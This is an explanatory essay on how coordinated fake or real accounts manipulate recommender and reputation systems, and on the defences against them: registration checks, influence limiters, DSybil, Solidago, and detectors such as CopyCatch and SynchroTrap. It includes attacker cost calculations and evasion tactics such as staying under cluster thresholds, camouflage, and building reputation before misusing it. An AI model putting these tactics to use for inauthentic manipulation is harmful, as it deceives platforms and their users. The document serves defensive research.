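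According to this entry, attackers could lower an account's reputation score by getting many other accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and had done so in March and April 2023. The entry classifies the attack as a denial of service, which normally means making a website or program unavailable, though here the target loses reach. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10. The underlying assessment by the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes the attack as simple to carry out over the internet without any help from the victim.

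In June 2023, MITRE marked the entry as disputed and added Twitter's reply. The company said that letting people unfollow, mute, block and report, and using those actions in ranking, was a "conscious design decision" and not a security vulnerability.

Twitter had a good reason to use these signals. If thousands of people independently block an account that sends them spam, the next person probably doesn't want its posts either. Ignoring the blocks would force each new user to discover the spammer alone. Discounting negative signals whenever many arrive at once would also protect someone who had just posted something many people found abusive.

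That explains why Twitter deliberately counted blocks, but not why it should count coordinated ones in full, since groups can abuse the count. Suppose 10,000 people see an account's posts and 200 of them, or 2%, block it. If 500 others then agree to open its page and block it, the rate rises to 700 out of 10,500, or 6.7%. The account now appears more than three times as disliked, although none of the original readers has changed their mind.

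A blocking campaign also concentrates its harm more than the fan campaign does. Promoting a song takes a few places from many artists, while blocking reduces the reach of one person, who may never find out why. It also harms readers who would have wanted to see that person's posts.

These arguments show that the attack was possible in principle, but the evidence that anyone carried it out is weak. MITRE's entry links to the developer's complaint, three Twitter posts, a blog article and the code, but doesn't include how many accounts attackers targeted or how far any score fell. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists exploitation as "none". This contradicts the original description, unless CISA was judging only the situation in 2025.

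A later allegation, in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025), is no better supported. The writer describes bots that replied to his posts and immediately blocked him, after which his likes and reposts fell. An economic historian told him the bots did this to make the algorithm reduce his reach. The writer admits it is hard to know whether this is true, and engagement can fall for many other reasons.

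When the problem became public, one user proposed counting negative signals only from accounts with a blue check. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, responded by asking who was behind the botnets and offering a million-dollar bounty "if convicted". He treated automated attacks as wrongdoing but didn't address what Twitter should do when 500 real people agree to block an account. Each of them is entitled not to see it, but that doesn't mean Twitter should count their blocks as 500 independent opinions when deciding what everybody else sees.

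A platform can therefore apply a block fully in the blocker's own feed and give it less weight elsewhere. The same approach suits feed training and fan campaigns, where removing the action would ignore what a real user wanted. The platform then has to estimate how many independent decisions produced a group of actions, which is still difficult but doesn't require judging anyone's motives.

### Negative signals in X's later code

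Twitter (now X) has since published newer versions of its ranking code. Its 2023 code already used predictions of negative feedback alongside the reputation score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as welcome because it let people improve their own feeds by marking posts they didn't want.

In the version X (2026) described in May, a neural network ranks all posts in the main feed. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* quotes X's claim that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most fixed rules. If so, a reputation score like the one in the 2023 code should no longer affect the ranking. In August 2026, X also released the weights for different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

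For each viewer $v$ and post $p$, the network predicts the probability of about sixty reactions. The code multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(v,p) = \sum_a w_a\, P(a \mid v,p).$$

Social Media Today, drawing on a Business Insider analysis, puts the weight of a like at 0.5 and a reply at about 5. The negative weights are −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block.

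*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that the weights apply to what the model expects a particular viewer to do, not to the number of reports a post has received. Some readers were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to have any effect.

Social Media Today infers that the penalties affect only the viewer concerned, which is true of the formula, but the probabilities come from a model trained on many users' behaviour. If 500 people report an author and X trains on those reports, the model may predict more reports from other people with similar histories. The blog post points out that coordinated reports could still have an effect through training or through separate moderation systems.

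A small change in the predicted chance of a report could matter a lot. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, and every other prediction is negligible. The likely like and reply add 0.10 to the post's total. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 1 in 2,000, it subtracts 0.117 and makes the total negative. According to the blog post, X then ranks the post below every post whose total isn't negative.

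The newer design makes the crude attack in the CVE entry less direct, but it may have turned an attack on a shared score into data poisoning. The code isn't enough to tell whether such an attack would work. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports experts' view that publishing the code reveals little, because the data behind the AI that fills the feed remain unclear.

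### The line in European and American law

The law also does not define manipulation in general terms. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the systemic risks of their services. They must consider how intentional manipulation contributes to those risks, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". The Act's introductory text gives fake accounts, bots and deceptive use as examples, and notes that manipulation is often coordinated.

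The Act doesn't define inauthentic use, and this duty falls on platforms, not on the people who click. Fake accounts clearly count as inauthentic use. A shopping agent is automated, but "exploitation" seems to mean more than using a service on a customer's behalf. Fans and blockers who use their real accounts could argue that their use is authentic, while a platform could reply that their campaign is still intentional manipulation. The Act requires platforms to reduce the risks they find and lists adapting a recommender as one of the measures, but it leaves platforms to decide which interactions to train on.

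The US Federal Trade Commission set a more precise boundary in a rule on reviews that took effect in October 2024. The rule bans buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, views and likes. An indicator is fake if it comes from a bot, a hijacked account or an account with no real person behind it, or if it otherwise fails to reflect a real person's or organisation's activities, opinions or experiences. The ban covers only indicators that the buyer or seller knew, or should have known, were fake, and that could materially misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose.

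Fans who replay a song without being paid and people who train their own feeds would therefore probably fall outside the ban. A like from a software agent might count as coming from a bot, but the agent's owner hasn't bought the like to exaggerate anyone's influence. Paid workers with real accounts are harder to classify, since their clicks reflect a real person's activity but perhaps not that person's opinion.

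Under the FTC's rule, a business may pay for a review, but it may not make the payment conditional on a positive or negative opinion, even if the reviewer sincerely holds that opinion. Under other FTC guidance, reviewers should disclose the payment. Fake reviews are illegal whether or not anyone paid for them.

The ban on fake indicators protects people who might trust a public number, so it is poorly suited to protecting training data. It covers purchased likes that a platform displays, even if the platform has already excluded them from training, but not fake viewing time that goes only to the recommender. Blocks, mutes and reports aren't public measures of influence, so even if bots carried out a campaign like the one described in CVE-2023-29218, it would fall outside this part of the rule.

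## Raising the cost of an account and rationing its influence

A platform can protect its training data in two ways before it examines any clicks. It can require something at registration that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a phone number or a passport. It can also give a new account's clicks very little weight until the account has a record of useful activity.

### What each check establishes

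The usual checks show something about the phone, the payment or the person behind an account, but they do not show that a click expresses a preference.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Somebody could read a text sent to that number | Whether a seller rented out the number |
| Challenge test, such as a CAPTCHA | Somebody or something solved a puzzle designed for people | Who solved it, and for how many accounts |
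| Device attestation | The request came from a genuine phone running the unaltered app | Who holds the phone, and how many accounts share it |
| Verified purchase | Money changed hands | Whether the seller paid the buyer back |
| Identity document | A document in that name exists | Who controls the account now |
| Proof of personhood | One living person stands behind one account | Why that person clicks |

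The strength of a phone check depends on the kind of number a platform accepts. The two sellers whose US Facebook verifications worked 21% and over 90% of the time differed largely in their SIM cards, according to the University of Cambridge. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data showing that they belong to a business provider, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier looks like any customer's, so a platform that refuses virtual numbers pushes attackers towards large banks of real phones. Some platforms also ban an internet address after a failed registration. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, and researchers could use the Cambridge index to check whether prices rise once the law takes effect.

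Challenge tests are easier to hand off to other people. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) point out in *DSybil* that an attacker can copy the puzzle onto another website and make visitors solve it to get in. Device attestation instead uses a secret key in the phone's hardware to sign a statement about the device and the app. The attacker then needs real phones, but can use each one for many accounts unless the platform limits the number of accounts per phone. A strict limit also affects families who share a phone.

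Purchases can put a price on influence itself. *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for marketplaces where software agents trade, has no ratings to work with and infers preferences from payments. One of its measures of how much buyer $b$ values provider $p$ adds up the recent payments between them:

$$w_{\$}(b,p) = \sum_i \delta(T-t_i)\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a payment's value in dollars and $\delta$ is 1 if the payment falls within a chosen period before time $T$ and 0 if it is older. An attacker who wants to raise this weight at an honest provider has to spend real money there. Paying an accomplice costs much less, since the money comes back. Three simple rating methods failed against a Sybil attack that cost very little, so *Anduin* proposes others that use the whole network of who pays whom.

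Identity documents come closest to solving the Sybil problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only a trusted certifying authority could eliminate such attacks, but that Douceur gave no method for ensuring each person gets only one certificate. In practice, staff have to check people by hand or face to face, which is expensive for a large service. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

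Proof of personhood aims to limit each person to one account without revealing who they are. An operator might scan a unique physical feature, or hold gatherings everywhere at the same hour and give each attendee one token. The resulting account resembles the single permanent pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick preferred.

Even a perfect check of this kind would admit 500 people who each sell their clicks. It would still make closing an account more effective, because the worker behind it couldn't open another and the seller would have to recruit someone new.

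### The attacker's budget

How much a check deters an attacker depends on how often they have to pass it. Suppose a campaign needs $N$ working accounts at any one time for $T$ weeks. If each account costs $p$ and lasts $L$ weeks, the accounts cost

$$C = \frac{N\,T}{L}\; p.$$

An attacker who keeps 500 accounts active for 12 weeks, when each account lasts four weeks and costs $0.50, must buy 1,500 accounts for $750. The $0.50 price is close to the average for a TikTok verification if only 21% of attempts succeed. Either doubling the price or halving the life of each account raises the total to $1,500.

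Accounts also cost something to run, because the attacker needs internet addresses and somebody to supervise the activity. If this costs $r$ per account per week, and the platform ignores clicks from accounts younger than $w$ weeks, the total becomes

$$C = \frac{N\,T}{L-w}\,(p + rL).$$

The table uses an invented running cost of $0.50 a week and a waiting period of one week.

| | Accounts only | With running costs | With running costs and a one-week wait |
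|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $750 | $3,750 | $5,000 |
| Price doubled to $1.00 | $1,500 | $4,500 | $6,000 |
| Life halved to two weeks | $1,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 |

Once running costs make up most of the total, doubling the price of an account adds only a fifth to it. Halving an account's life adds much more if there is a waiting period, because each account then spends half its life waiting and the attacker needs 6,000 of them. A platform may therefore gain more from finding false accounts quickly than from making registration harder. The formula assumes that every account lasts equally long. If lives vary, some accounts will outlast a wait longer than the average life.

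The removal rates in the NATO centre's experiment are the best public evidence of how long accounts last. If every account faced the same risk of removal each week, accounts would last an average of about three weeks on X and 20 weeks on Instagram.

These costs affect buyers who rent engagement much less. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought some 90,000 views or 200 comments, which is about five euro cents per comment. If a provider uses a $0.50 account for 1,000 jobs, doubling the account's price adds 0.05 cents to the cost of each job.

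Whether $9,000 would deter anyone depends on what the promotion is worth. A seller who makes $5 on each extra sale needs 1,800 of them to break even.

### How the influence limiter works

A platform can also limit each account's influence. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) summarise the Influence Limiter, a rule they published a year earlier. It limits how far each account can move the predictions for one target user, or for a group of people who all get the same recommendations.

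The platform first chooses the number of false accounts it wants to withstand, $n$, and the total damage it will tolerate, $c$. Each account starts with a reputation of $c/n$. When an account rates an item, the recommender works out what it would now predict for Alice, but the limiter lets the prediction move only part of the way. In a simple version for predictions between 0 and 1, if $q$ is the old prediction, $q'$ the one the account's rating would lead to, and $R$ its reputation, the new prediction is

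$$q_{\text{new}} = q + \min(1,R)\,(q'-q).$$

Later, Alice rates the item herself. If $y$ is her verdict, from 0 for bad to 1 for good, the account's reputation changes by the amount it reduced or increased the squared error:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + (y-q)^2 - (y-q_{\text{new}})^2.$$

Suppose $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 100, so a new account has a reputation of 0.01. The prediction for a film is 0.5. The account's rating would raise it to 0.9, but the limiter raises it only to 0.504. If Alice likes the film, the account's reputation grows to about 0.014, and its next rating counts for 40% more. If she dislikes it, the reputation falls to about 0.006.

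The squared error can't exceed 1, so an account that moves a prediction 1% of the way can add at most 0.01 to the error. Its reputation therefore never drops below zero, and its total harm can't exceed the good it has done plus its starting allowance of $c/n$. With $n$ false accounts, the attacker's net damage is at most $c$. Resnick and Sami call such a recommender $(n,c)$-robust. The guarantee holds for any number of honest raters, and someone who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

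However, the guarantee is weaker than a shop might assume. In the example, 100 new accounts that all rate the same bad film as highly as possible can raise its prediction for Alice from 0 to 0.63. This adds only 0.40 to the squared error, well within the limit of 1, but it may be enough for someone who wants to promote a single product. If the platform sets $c$ to 0.1, the same accounts can raise the prediction only to about 0.10.

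Because the limit applies to net damage, an attacker can also build up influence before misusing it. A group of accounts can rate ordinary films helpfully for months and then use all their reputation to promote one product. By the limiter's measure, Alice is no worse off overall, but she gets a false recommendation that benefits the seller. Resnick and Sami chose a net limit because a fixed limit on each item would discard more information from good raters.

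The rule also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. A false rating can distort the predictions the recommender makes after later ratings arrive. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious danger in recommenders than in the betting markets that inspired their method. An attacker who knows the algorithm can predict this later effect.

### The information a platform has to discard

The limiter treats honest newcomers and false accounts the same way. If every film Alice sees is like the one in the example and she likes them all, an accurate new rater needs 15 ratings to gain full influence. A starting reputation of 0.001 raises this to 22 ratings, and 0.0001 raises it to 29. Withstanding ten times as many false accounts requires about seven more ratings from each accurate newcomer.

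This is an instance of a general result. In their first paper, Resnick and Sami proved that the total extra error from limiting an honest rater's influence, across everything that person rates, grows no faster than $\log(n/c)$. In 2008 they proved that some loss is unavoidable, because any $(n,c)$-robust recommender must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows as $\log(n/c)$.

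The proof relies on attackers who rate at random. Some of them will agree with Alice on their first few items by luck, and nobody can then reliably tell them from people who share her taste. A recommender that restricts lucky guessers must therefore often restrict well-informed newcomers too. If the number of false accounts is unlimited, a robust recommender has to discard everything genuine raters contribute, which makes it useless. An earned-influence rule therefore still needs registration checks to keep $n$ finite. The checks don't need to be very strict, because the amount of genuine information discarded grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

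### DSybil and its guides

Another approach uses links of trust between users to limit false votes. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) limits an attacker's votes to roughly the number of links between the attacker's accounts and honest users. Yu, Shi and colleagues object that this is still too many for a recommender, where perhaps 1% of users vote on a given item. On a site with a million users who have ten links each, an attacker who takes over 1,000 accounts could cast about 10,000 false votes, as many as an average item gets from everyone else.

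Their alternative, DSybil, judges accounts by whether their votes helped a particular user, Alice. They designed it for services such as Digg, where people voted for news stories they liked. It assumes that every story is either good or bad for Alice and that some honest users, called guides, rarely vote for stories she considers bad. It also assumes that a few of these guides together vote for a large share of the good stories. Alice has to use the service long enough for trust to build up.

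Every account begins with no trust. If the accounts that voted for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, the story is "overwhelming" and DSybil can recommend it. If no story qualifies, DSybil picks one at random. When Alice likes a randomly picked story, DSybil divides 0.5 units of trust among the voters who had none and then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. When she dislikes any recommended story, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

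Nobody gains trust when Alice likes an overwhelming story, because she would have received it without further votes. Otherwise, false accounts could gain trust by voting for stories that were already certain to succeed. Yu and colleagues show that, without this rule, the number of bad recommendations could grow in proportion to the number of false accounts.

Let $M$ be the most false accounts that vote for any one story, $W$ the most honest ones, $p$ the share of stories that are good, and $D$ the number of guides needed to cover a share $f$ of the good stories. The expected number of bad recommendations over Alice's whole time on the service is at most

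$$\frac{1+2p}{p f}\; D\,\big\lceil \log_2 4(W+M) \big\rceil.$$

With $p$ at 0.5, $f$ at 0.6 and five guides, the limit is about 730 bad recommendations if each story gets a million false votes, and 1,200 if each gets ten billion. If Alice reads 20 stories a day for a year, 1,200 is about 16% of them. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed share of good stories, no algorithm can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor.

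The DSybil researchers estimated the number of guides from a year of Digg data, with 496,622 users and 44.7 million votes on 36,103 stories. Even if only one user in 100 shared Alice's taste, fewer than five guides would cover 60% of the stories, because some people vote far more than others. If everyone voted equally often, it would take about 240. The data don't show who shares whose taste, so the researchers picked the guides at random. With ten billion false votes per story, they estimate about 12% of recommendations would be bad, or 4% if Alice had already used DSybil for a month when the attack began.

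DSybil can withstand an unlimited number of false accounts over time. This is consistent with the 2008 result because DSybil's guarantee still requires a limit on how many false accounts vote for any one story. Yu and colleagues propose a computer puzzle that starts only once votes on a story pass a threshold such as a billion. Each account must then spend a minute of computing time every week to keep voting. A weekly puzzle keeps using up the attacker's computing time, unlike a single test at registration. Casting ten billion votes on one story would take about a million hijacked computers.

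### Clicks, embeddings and later attempts

Both methods can in principle use implicit feedback. Resnick and Sami count browsing and buying as ratings, and DSybil can treat the time Alice spends reading a story as her verdict on it. But both methods need a reliable verdict from Alice, and clicks often don't provide one. If she clicks because of a misleading title, for instance, the attacker's accounts gain influence.

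A bigger difficulty with deep models is measuring how much one account's rating changed one prediction, which the limiter requires. An item-similarity recommender can calculate this by comparing the prediction before and after adding the rating. In a neural recommender, an exact measurement would require training the model twice, once with the rating and once without it.

Keeping a separate reputation for every pair of users would also be impractical on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Pooling the reputations would save space, but an attacker's accounts could then raise each other's reputations by posing as satisfied readers. Resnick and Sami list combining evidence from several users safely as an unsolved problem.

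A simpler method is to multiply each account's training error by a weight that grows with its record. If new accounts have a weight of one tenth, the attacker in the earlier similarity example needs 430 fake users instead of 43. There is no such simple calculation for neural models. If nearly all the positive examples of an obscure item come from low-weight accounts, repeated training can still move its embedding towards them, though more slowly, and the theorems above don't bound the damage in that case.

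Later theory has extended the guarantees, but not to deep models. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, gives a protocol that helps people decide whether to accept a suggestion, such as a film. It works for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a service. If each user makes $k$ choices, each dishonest user may cause the honest ones a loss that grows as $k^{2/3}$, and Christiano proves that no protocol can reduce this below the order of $k^{1/2}$. For 1,000 choices, the two bounds are 100 and about 32, ignoring constants. The protocol assumes verifiable identities. It also only accepts or rejects suggestions, so it can't find the best of several hundred similar items, which is a recommender's main job. A trustworthy item may also be irrelevant to the person who gets it, so *Web3Recommend* (2023) combines trust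 between users with personalised recommendations.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to ration influence, which Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has used since September 2023. By the 2024 version of the paper, over 10,000 people had made more than 190,000 comparisons on the site.

Users start with a trust of 1 if they have an email address from an organisation that controls who gets one. They can vouch for others, but the total trust they pass on directly is less than 0.8, however many people they vouch for. If all the vouches from one fully trusted person were false, those vouches could add at most 4 units of trust across the whole network, including the trust that the false accounts pass on to each other.

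Untrusted users also get some say. For each video, the extra voting weight that the system gives to people beyond their own trust can total at most

$$2 + 0.1 \times (\text{total trust of those who compared it}).$$

If 30 fully trusted people have compared a video, the limit is 5, so a thousand fake accounts would get a weight of 0.005 each and together count as much as five trusted people. When the site combines everyone's scores, those accounts could still raise a video from 0 to at most 45 on its scale from −100 to 100.

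In simulations, stricter limits kept the scores useful when many users were untrustworthy, but made them less accurate than looser limits did when most users were honest. Hoang and colleagues collected no systematic feedback from Tournesol's users, and a successful launch doesn't show how well the system would withstand a determined attack. Tournesol also asks people which of two videos they would recommend more widely, a comparison that takes more thought than a click and produces far less data.

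Disagreement among honest people can also weaken such systems. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates X's system for choosing which user-written corrections to show beside posts. When honest raters were polarised or favoured their own side, a smaller share of coordinated bad raters could suppress 90% of helpful notes. A reputation rule for a recommender could have the same weakness if it treats users with unusual tastes as though they were acting in bad faith.

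### What admission control costs genuine users

Newcomers lose influence under all these rules, and an attack can make the loss worse. Yu and colleagues describe a "choking attack" on DSybil, in which false accounts vote for a good story until it becomes overwhelming. Honest newcomers who vote for the same story then gain no trust. On Tournesol, with 30 trusted users, 50 real newcomers who compare the same video as 950 fake accounts would each get 0.005 of a vote, because all 1,000 share the same small allowance. Without the fake accounts, each newcomer would get 0.1 of a vote.

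Giving new users less weight also hurts new items, some more than others. Suppose each new user counts for a tenth of an established one. If 30 of a video's first 100 viewers are new, the model learns as much as it would from 73 established viewers. If the video is in a language whose speakers have only just started joining the service, 90 of its first 100 viewers may be new, and the model learns as much as it would from 19. The weighting would therefore give the least influence to the users about whom the model has the least data.

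Privacy is harder to protect because the platform has to link an account's actions over a long time. Someone who deletes their history or starts a new account loses the influence they earned. Tournesol lets people rate a video privately, which can protect someone who approves of a video criticising their government or employer. But it gives private ratings half the weight of public ones, since outsiders can't audit them. Yu and colleagues say that checking passports or credit cards often scares users away, and that phone checks also raise privacy concerns. They add that charging for accounts would undermine the reason online recommenders are popular.

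A platform that requires a phone number can exclude people without identity documents, even if it never asks for the documents itself. The photo identification rules that help make false accounts expensive in Japan and Australia can also prevent someone without papers from getting a phone number. A platform can reduce this harm by verifying people only before their clicks influence other people's recommendations, though the shared model would then learn little about those who can't pass the check.

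## Filtering interactions before they reach training

An account that passes every check at registration can still send false interactions, so a platform also has to decide which recorded events to train on. It can judge each event alone, look at an account's whole history, or compare accounts. Comparing accounts can take hours, and a model that updates every half hour may have learned from the false events by then.

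### Rate limits and validity rules

The simplest filter is a rate limit, which caps the number of actions an account can perform in a given time. If a platform accepts 100 likes an hour from each account and a program sends 10,000 through one account in an hour, the platform rejects 99% of them. But the cap doesn't stop 500 accounts from liking a video once each.

A validity rule defines which events count. A video service might count a view only after 30 seconds of playback, count repeated views by one account only once a day, and reject clicks on items it never showed to that user. Monolith's joiner has a similar effect, although its purpose isn't security. It needs the features of the original request to make a training example, so an action without a matching request can't become one.

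These rules make an attack only slightly harder. A thousand views of 30 seconds each take more than eight hours of playback, but 100 browser windows running at once can finish them in five minutes. The program that manipulated YouTube's lists in 2017 already let each video play for about three minutes.

Validity rules can also discard interactions that reflect genuine interest. A 30-second minimum watch time would remove every view of a 20-second video. The platform can set a lower minimum for short videos, but any minimum affects what the model learns to recommend, because it favours items that people watch for longer.

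A platform can also check, just before training, that the user hasn't undone the action. Twitter's trend list lacked such a check, so deleted posts could create trends.

### Minimum-occurrence filters

Liu and colleagues built another kind of filter into Monolith to save memory. In their production models, popular users and items may appear millions of times in the data, while unpopular ones appear no more than ten times. The model can't learn much about an identity from so few examples. Monolith therefore gives an identity a row in the embedding table only after it has appeared a minimum number of times, which engineers set for each model. Another filter admits identities partly at random, and embeddings expire after a set period of inactivity.

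A minimum interaction count can block a very small attack by accident. If the minimum is ten, a new product with three genuine clicks and five fake ones gets no embedding of its own. But two more fake clicks would bring it to the minimum, while an honest seller's product with eight genuine clicks would still be excluded.

The filter also leaves the false events in the training data. A fake account that clicks only once may never get an embedding, but its click can still serve as a positive example for the target item. To work as a security measure, the filter would have to count only appearances that the platform has some reason to trust.

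### Classifiers on profile statistics

A classifier can judge an account by everything it has done. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, tested one that uses five statistics of a user's ratings. One of the five measures how far the user disagrees with everyone else:

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u} \frac{|r_{ui}-\bar{r}_i|}{o_i}.$$

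Here $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ rated, $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, $\bar{r}_i$ is the item's average rating and $o_i$ is its number of ratings. A five-star rating of a film that averages three stars adds 0.2 to the sum if the film has ten ratings, but only 0.004 if it has 500. Unusual ratings of obscure items therefore raise the statistic most. Both fake users who promote an obscure film and genuine fans of obscure films give such ratings.

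Fang and colleagues trained the classifier on 150 genuine users and 150 fake users generated with the attack they wanted to detect. The classifier labelled every other user according to the most similar of these 300. The researchers then removed every user labelled fake and recomputed the recommendations. The table shows the results for their own attack on a set of Amazon video ratings, with ten recommendations per user.

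| Fake users as a share of genuine users | Fake users missed | Hit ratio without the classifier | Hit ratio with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18.8% | 3.23% | 0.64% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 6.25% | 1.97% |
| 3% | 33.5% | 18.28% | 10.28% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 29.66% | 17.88% |

The classifier removed most of the effect of the smallest attack but less than half of the effect of the largest. It also removed about 7% of genuine users in every case. In the 1% attack, only about one in ten of the users it removed was fake.

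The classifier seems to have harmed the target items too. Even with no attack, their average hit ratio fell from 0.19% to 0.08% when the classifier was in use. Fang and colleagues don't explain this, but the genuine users the classifier removed may have included some of the few who had rated those videos.

As in the test by Huang and colleagues, the classifier had the advantage of training on examples of the attack it faced. A real platform has to label its own examples, and Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that a detector trained this way can't find attacks the operator missed while labelling.

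### Why accurate filters flag so many genuine users

Even an accurate filter can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones, because genuine accounts are so much more common. Suppose 1% of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and its filter catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts. The filter would flag 950,000 fake accounts and 990,000 genuine ones, so about 51% of its flags would be wrong.

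If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that are fake, $r$ the share of fakes the filter catches and $f$ the share of genuine accounts it flags, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The same filter gives very different results if fake accounts are more or less common.

| Fake accounts | Fakes flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
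| 10% | 9,500,000 | 900,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 990,000 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |

Experiments that use equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts can make a filter look far more precise than it would be in use. If 1% of accounts are fake, a filter that catches 95% of them must flag no more than about one genuine account in 10,000 to reach 99% precision.

A second test can improve precision. Suppose it also catches 95% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine accounts, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Both tests then flag 902,500 fakes and 9,900 genuine accounts, a precision of almost 99%. But unusual behaviour that triggers one test will probably trigger the other too. If the second test flags 30% of the genuine accounts that the first one flagged, precision rises only to about 75%.

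### Accounts that act in step

Comparing accounts can reveal coordination that no single account would show. One person may like an unknown bakery, but 50 strangers are much less likely to all like the same bakery, plumber and diet pill within the same few hours.

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, describe a system that Facebook used to find such groups. It looks for at least $n$ users who have all liked the same $m$ pages, with the likes for each page falling close together:

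$$|L_{ij}-t_j| \le \Delta t \quad \text{for every user } i \text{ and page } j \text{ in the group},$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the time when user $i$ liked page $j$, and $t_j$ is the centre of that page's time window. Each page has its own window, so a group that likes one page in January and another in July still counts. The working version also allows each user to miss some of the pages.

Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect on a seller of likes with invented limits of 20 users, five pages and one week. Without the rule, a seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could deliver 100,000 likes in a week. Under the strict form of the rule, the seller's simplest strategy is to use all the accounts for four customers and only 19 accounts for each of the other 96, which makes 5,824 likes.

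The Facebook team manually investigated 22 groups that CopyCatch had found and confirmed that the likes in all 22 came from deception. The sample is small, so the true error rate could still be as high as about one group in eight. In 13 of the groups, the cause was a malicious browser extension, so many of the likes probably came from real people's accounts without their knowledge.

#### How SynchroTrap works

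CopyCatch assumes that a user performs each action once, as with a page like. SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, can also handle repeated actions such as logins. It works as follows:

1. Separate the log by type of action, such as page likes or photo uploads, because a campaign may involve only one type.
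2. Reduce each action to a user, a time and an object that the attacker can't easily vary. For page likes this is the page, and for logins it is the internet address.
3. Count two users' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour.
4. Count the matches between pairs of users each day, add up the counts over a longer period such as a week, and calculate how similar each pair is.
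5. Link any two users whose similarity is above a threshold.
6. Put all users who are connected, directly or through others, into one cluster, and discard clusters of fewer than about 200 accounts.
7. In the remaining clusters, cancel those actions of each account that match at least one action of every other member.

If users $i$ and $j$ performed $A_i$ and $A_j$ actions, and $M_{ij}$ of these match, their similarity is

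$$\mathrm{Sim}(i,j) = \frac{M_{ij}}{A_i + A_j - M_{ij}}.$$

Two accounts with ten and twelve likes, eight of which match, have a similarity of 8/14, or 0.57. Two ordinary users with ten likes each and one chance match have a similarity of 1/19, or 0.05. SynchroTrap can also calculate similarity for one object at a time, which helps when accounts in a group share an IP address but otherwise behave differently.

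#### Results at Facebook and Instagram

Cao and colleagues studied the system's output for August 2013. Facebook's security team inspected random samples of the accounts to estimate precision.

| Type of action | Campaigns | Accounts | Actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 357 million | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 65 million | 99.7% |
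| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 4 million | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 48 million | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 29 million | 100% |

Facebook's existing methods had missed about 76% of the accounts in the page-like campaigns and 89% of those in the Instagram campaigns. This is strong evidence that comparing accounts reveals manipulation that other checks overlook. Nobody had a complete list of the fake activity, so it is unclear how much SynchroTrap itself missed. Cao and colleagues did not measure any effect on recommendations.

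The system was too slow to protect a model that trains continuously, because its daily comparisons took a few hours and its weekly calculation took about 15. A platform that trains in daily or weekly batches could wait for the results. Cao and colleagues suggest a faster filter, which a platform that trains online could build from those results by blocking new activity from the IP addresses and browser cookies of known campaigns.

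#### Campaigns too small to notice

Both systems detect large operations better than small ones. The 43 fake users in the earlier similarity example share only two items, so CopyCatch would not flag them under the hypothetical limits above. SynchroTrap might link them but would then discard the cluster as too small.

However, an attacker who rents those 43 accounts shares them with the provider's other customers. The accounts may have promoted hundreds of other items together, which would expose them. To avoid this, the attacker has to create new accounts and use them only for this attack, which costs more than renting.

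Fake accounts can also hide their connections by interacting with things that honest people like. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) call this camouflage in *FRAUDAR* and try to limit how much it helps. Many earlier methods looked for a group of accounts and products with many links to each other and few to anything else. If the accounts also review bestsellers, the group no longer looks isolated. A detector can counter this by giving less weight to links to popular products, because two unrelated accounts are much more likely to share a bestseller than five obscure products. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Algorithm Detects Online Fraudsters*, the researchers tested FRAUDAR on data covering 41.7 million Twitter users.

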